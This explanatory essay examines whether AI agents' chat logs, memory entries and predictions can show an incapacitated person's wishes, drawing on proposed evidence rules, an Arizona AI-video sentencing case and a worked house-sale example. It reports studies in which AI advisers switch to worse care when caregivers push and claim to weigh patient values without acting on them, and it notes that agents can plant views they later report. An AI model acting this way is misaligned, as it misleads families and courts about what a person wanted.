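The draft would probably not cover an agent's conversation history, since a person's own words are not the software's opinion. It would probably cover a prediction such as "80 percent likely to sell", which would be hard to defend because nobody has validated such a prediction for decisions like this one. The memory entry is harder to classify because writing "wants to downsize" takes interpretation, but a human secretary could write the same note without being an expert. These are inferences from the draft, which no court has applied.

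Courts may never apply proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The public could comment on the first version until February 16, 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May the committee decided to study its redraft further instead of publishing it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

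The committee also has a working draft of a Rule 901(c) on evidence faked with generative AI. A party who alleges a fake would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The committee has held the draft back because few courts have faced the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced such a challenge. Chat logs are easier to fake than video because anybody can type one. A fake log that a relative typed by hand would fall outside a rule about generative AI.

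### The statement in Christopher Pelkey's voice

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the 2025 sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of him addressed the court in words she had written. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the likeness said it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

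Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes him as saying it felt "genuine" and that its "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had sought.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because Lang had relied on an unreliable video. Krasean and Wong (2026), in *Arizona manslaughter sentencing vacated due to use of AI 'victim impact statement'*, report that the court also considered the video prejudicial. The state and the family had argued that it clearly credited Wales as its maker and was no different from other videos at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona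 Appeal* (2026).

That argument has some force. Nobody hid that the likeness was artificial, and Wales may have judged her brother's character well. CBS News reports that the family was angry and had asked for the maximum sentence, so she was apparently not just attributing her own feelings to him. But a judge who calls the forgiveness genuine is treating a sister's opinion about her brother as if he had expressed it. She could have told the court in her own voice that he would have forgiven Horcasitas, which would have made it clear that the opinion was hers.

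The appeal court found an AI video depicting a victim too unreliable to consider at an Arizona sentencing, even though sentencing judges can usually consider evidence that trial rules would exclude. The ruling is a good reason not to let an agent present its prediction in the principal's voice. It does not decide whether an agent may quote a living person's stored words, because Wales wrote the likeness's lines for the sentencing.

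### Who typed it, and was it an instruction?

*Conroy*'s factors, such as how old, thoughtful and specific a remark was, also apply to a log. But a log raises some questions that a conversation between friends does not.

Somebody has to establish who typed the messages. Couples share tablets, grandchildren borrow phones, and carers type for people whose hands shake. A relative may have logged in as the principal to get something done. Her usual spelling, the device and details only she would know can help to identify her, and a voice recording would often settle who gave the instruction.

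The principal's purpose in using the words also matters, because people often give assistants sentences that do not express their own wishes. "Tell the buyer I'm ready to walk away" may be a negotiating position. A novelist may ask for help with a character who wants to die. Someone may type an order to see how the agent responds, or dictate an angry letter she does not mean to send. The surrounding conversation usually shows which of these it was, and what happened next may show it too. A woman who gives an instruction, confirms it and lets the agent carry it out has shown much more commitment than one who types the same words and then leaves the conversation.

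### Whose wish does the agent reflect?

An agent can help produce the statement it later reports. If it suggests downsizing and the principal types "yeah, maybe", the log records her agreement to an idea that came from the software. Some participants in the CPR study ended up agreeing with the agent, and if only their final answers had been kept, they would have looked like settled views. A reader of the log should check who raised the subject first, and give more weight to what the principal said before the agent made a suggestion.

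After a person loses capacity, someone else asks the AI questions on their behalf. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI adviser's recommendations depend on what a caregiver asks for. They used clinical guidelines and professional reference works to prepare 450 cases about older adults, children and animals. A model playing a doctor or vet advised a simulated caregiver over up to five exchanges, and in some conversations the caregiver asked for a clinically worse option. In those conversations, models that had first given appropriate advice in response to a neutral question switched to inappropriate care more often than in neutral conversations, by 10 to 51 percentage points depending on the model.

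In 112 of the cases about older adults, the researchers compared the same poor request from the patient and from the patient's adult child. The patient's request increased switching by 35.4 points and the child's by 33.4, a difference that could easily be chance. When the child made the request, the models seldom asked about the patient's preferences or advised checking them. They did so in 12.6 percent of the first inappropriate responses, and in 17.5 percent of final responses in conversations where the care stayed appropriate.

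The true effect may be smaller than these figures suggest, because another AI model judged the responses. In a sample that two medical trainees also reviewed, the AI judge found that switching rose by 46.7 points, while the trainees found increases of 20.0 and 16.7. The experiment tested medical advice and did not ask the models to report anyone's wishes. Still, it suggests that when a son asks an agent what his mother wanted, the answer may shift toward what he hopes to hear. In a test on children's cases, an instruction to put the patient first reduced switching from 56.7 to 42.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 80.8 to 77.2 percent for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model.

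A family can guard against this by saving the exact question along with the answer. They can also ask the agent for the best evidence that the incapacitated person would have wanted the opposite.

An agent's assurance that it considered a patient's wishes is also weak evidence that those wishes affected its recommendation. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models two patient descriptions, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Some versions added a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time. They also rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and those ratings shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible change, although the paper also gives a figure of 3 to 7 percent, which does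 not fit its own index.

In a follow-up test, telling GPT-5.2 to start by listing the patient's values slightly reduced the change. When no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations at 3.5 on average, while two of the other models rated theirs at 2.0. An agent's recommendation for a patient who has stated no preference may therefore depend partly on which company's model the agent uses.

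This was a small pilot that ran each combination once, and nobody knows how much the recommendations should have changed. A patient with chest pain may need the same tests whatever she values. But the result is a good reason to check whether her wishes changed the recommendation, rather than whether the agent mentioned them.

### Can someone else check the record, and who gains?

Asking the agent whether its record is complete does not help much, because its answer depends on the same record. A relative or, better, a court-appointed investigator should get the whole history from the provider, not just the passages the agent selected. This is easier if every memory entry links to its source message and the agent can add to its log but not alter it. Rule 707's draft note would make such features relevant in federal court but would not require them.

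The agent's provider may also gain from the answer. It might earn a referral fee on a sale, or keep collecting a subscription while the agent manages her affairs. An agent instructed to keep her accounts in balance is more likely to recommend selling her house, whatever she wanted. The relative who set up the agent may have an interest too. An agent's log can still count as evidence, like the testimony of a witness who stands to inherit, but the possible gain is a reason to rely on the parts that other people can verify.

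### Selling Ruth's house

Suppose Ruth, a 74-year-old widow, has a stroke and can no longer make decisions about her property. Her AI agent has handled her bills and email for five years, and it now proposes to sell her house. It has the following material:

- an instruction to keep the house, which Ruth signed four years ago
- a message she sent late one night two years ago: "just sell everything"
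- a log of monthly payments to her sister over three years
- a memory entry that reads "wants to downsize", with no source
- its own prediction that there is an 80 percent chance she would sell

The AI agent has no authority of its own to sell Ruth's house. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which more than half the states have adopted, only a person or an organization can hold a power of attorney, so software cannot. Ruth's son could sell the house if she had given him a power of attorney that covers real estate and remains valid after she loses capacity. He would have to follow her reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. If nobody holds such a power, a court can appoint a conservator, who in many states would need a judge's permission to sell her home.

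All of that is law, but Rule 707 is only a proposal. No statute or ruling sets out how to weigh an agent's five items, so the grades below are inferences from how courts have treated remarks, documents and conduct in medical cases.

| Item | What it shows | Main doubt | Weight on selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed instruction | She had decided to keep the house | Whether she foresaw being unable to live there | Strong, against |
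| "Just sell everything" | She was fed up that night | Vague, and she did not act on it | Weak, for |
| Payments to her sister | She wanted to support her sister | They may have continued automatically | Little, either way |
| "Wants to downsize" | Where to search in the history | It may only restate the late-night message | None until someone finds the source |
| 80 percent prediction | What the software calculated | Nobody has tested it, and it may count other items again | None by itself |

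Ruth's signed instruction deserves the most weight, but her son should find out why she gave it. New Jersey requires anyone who departs from the terms of a medical directive to point to something the person did not foresee, and that rule is a sensible guide here too. If Ruth wrote that she always wanted to be able to come home, a permanent move to a nursing home would be relevant. If she wanted her sister to have somewhere to live, the stroke is no reason to depart from the instruction. The payments make that second reason more believable.

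The payments are good evidence about a different decision, whether to keep supporting Ruth's sister. They are stronger evidence if Ruth approved each one, or raised the amount when her sister lost a job, than if she set them up once and forgot about them.

Ruth's message might have followed an estimate for a new roof, and "everything" might have meant her shares. Her agent could have contacted a realtor the next morning, but in two years she never asked it to. That is some evidence that she did not mean what she said.

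The other two items may add nothing to this message. Suppose the software starts with even odds that Ruth would sell, and that people who would sell are twice as likely to send such a message as people who would not. The odds become 2 to 1. If the software saved the message as "wants to downsize" and then treats that note as separate evidence of the same strength, it doubles the odds again:

1 × 2 × 2 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80 percent

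One late-night message could account for the whole prediction. The prediction changes if the agent counts the message once and includes the signed instruction. If people who would keep the house are six times as likely to sign such an instruction as people who would sell, the odds that the principal would sell are 2 to 6, a probability of 25 percent.

Even if the 80 percent estimate were right, it might not justify selling Ruth's house. It might be impossible to buy the house back, and a sale could also undo a gift in her will. If wrongly selling is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping the house for now, a sale is justified only if the probability that she would sell exceeds 90 percent.

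Renting the house out for six months would also help pay for Ruth's care, and a mistake would harm her much less. If wrongly renting it out is as bad as wrongly leaving it empty, her son needs to be just over 50 percent sure that she would accept tenants. The agent's prediction does not establish this, since some people who would sell would hate having tenants. But renting is compatible with her signed instruction. Many people recover some speech and understanding in the first months after a stroke, so by the end of the lease she may be able to say what she wants.

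If unpaid care bills would force a sale at a bad price within two months, a mistaken decision to wait would do more harm, so the threshold for selling falls. Ruth's son might then be right to sell even though she would probably have refused. He should say openly that he is selling because she needs the care, rather than claim that she wanted to downsize.

### Should casual chat count at all?

The best argument for using full conversation histories concerns patients who have outlived their friends but talked to an assistant every day. Such a patient's history records her exact words and their dates, including what she said on both sides of the question.

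That advantage disappears if people search the history selectively. Suppose one message in a thousand expresses a passing mood that she would disown the next day. A history of 20,000 messages then contains about twenty of these, and a relative could search for just one and cite it as evidence of her wishes.

Searching these records can also invade a person's privacy. People tell assistants things they would not tell their families, and a search about Ruth's house could reveal what she thinks of her son. Most states have adopted a uniform law on access to digital accounts. It generally lets someone who holds a power of attorney get the content of the person's electronic communications only if the power expressly allows this. It is unclear whether conversations with software count as such communications.

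Signing a directive is a decision, but people rarely mean casual chat, such as a complaint typed at midnight, as instructions. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposed "autonomy algorithm" that would use even less deliberate material. It would mine health records and social media activity, including likes, to estimate whether a patient would consent to treatment. Private chat with an assistant is probably more candid than a social media post, but people might be less candid if they knew a court could read it.

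This objection is a good reason not to treat chat as binding, but chat is still relevant. Nancy Cruzan was not giving her housemate an instruction either, and the trial judge was right to consider what she said. However, Cruzan could expect her housemate to remember the conversation and repeat it to her family, while many people who type to an assistant do not expect anyone to read what they write.

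An agent could ask its principal, while she is well, which conversations her family may search if she loses capacity, and for which decisions. If she agrees to a search, it carries out her own choice. If she says no, her family should respect that, even if the conversations might show what she wanted. If nobody asked her, a neutral person could search only for the subject in dispute and give both sides the relevant passages with the surrounding conversation.
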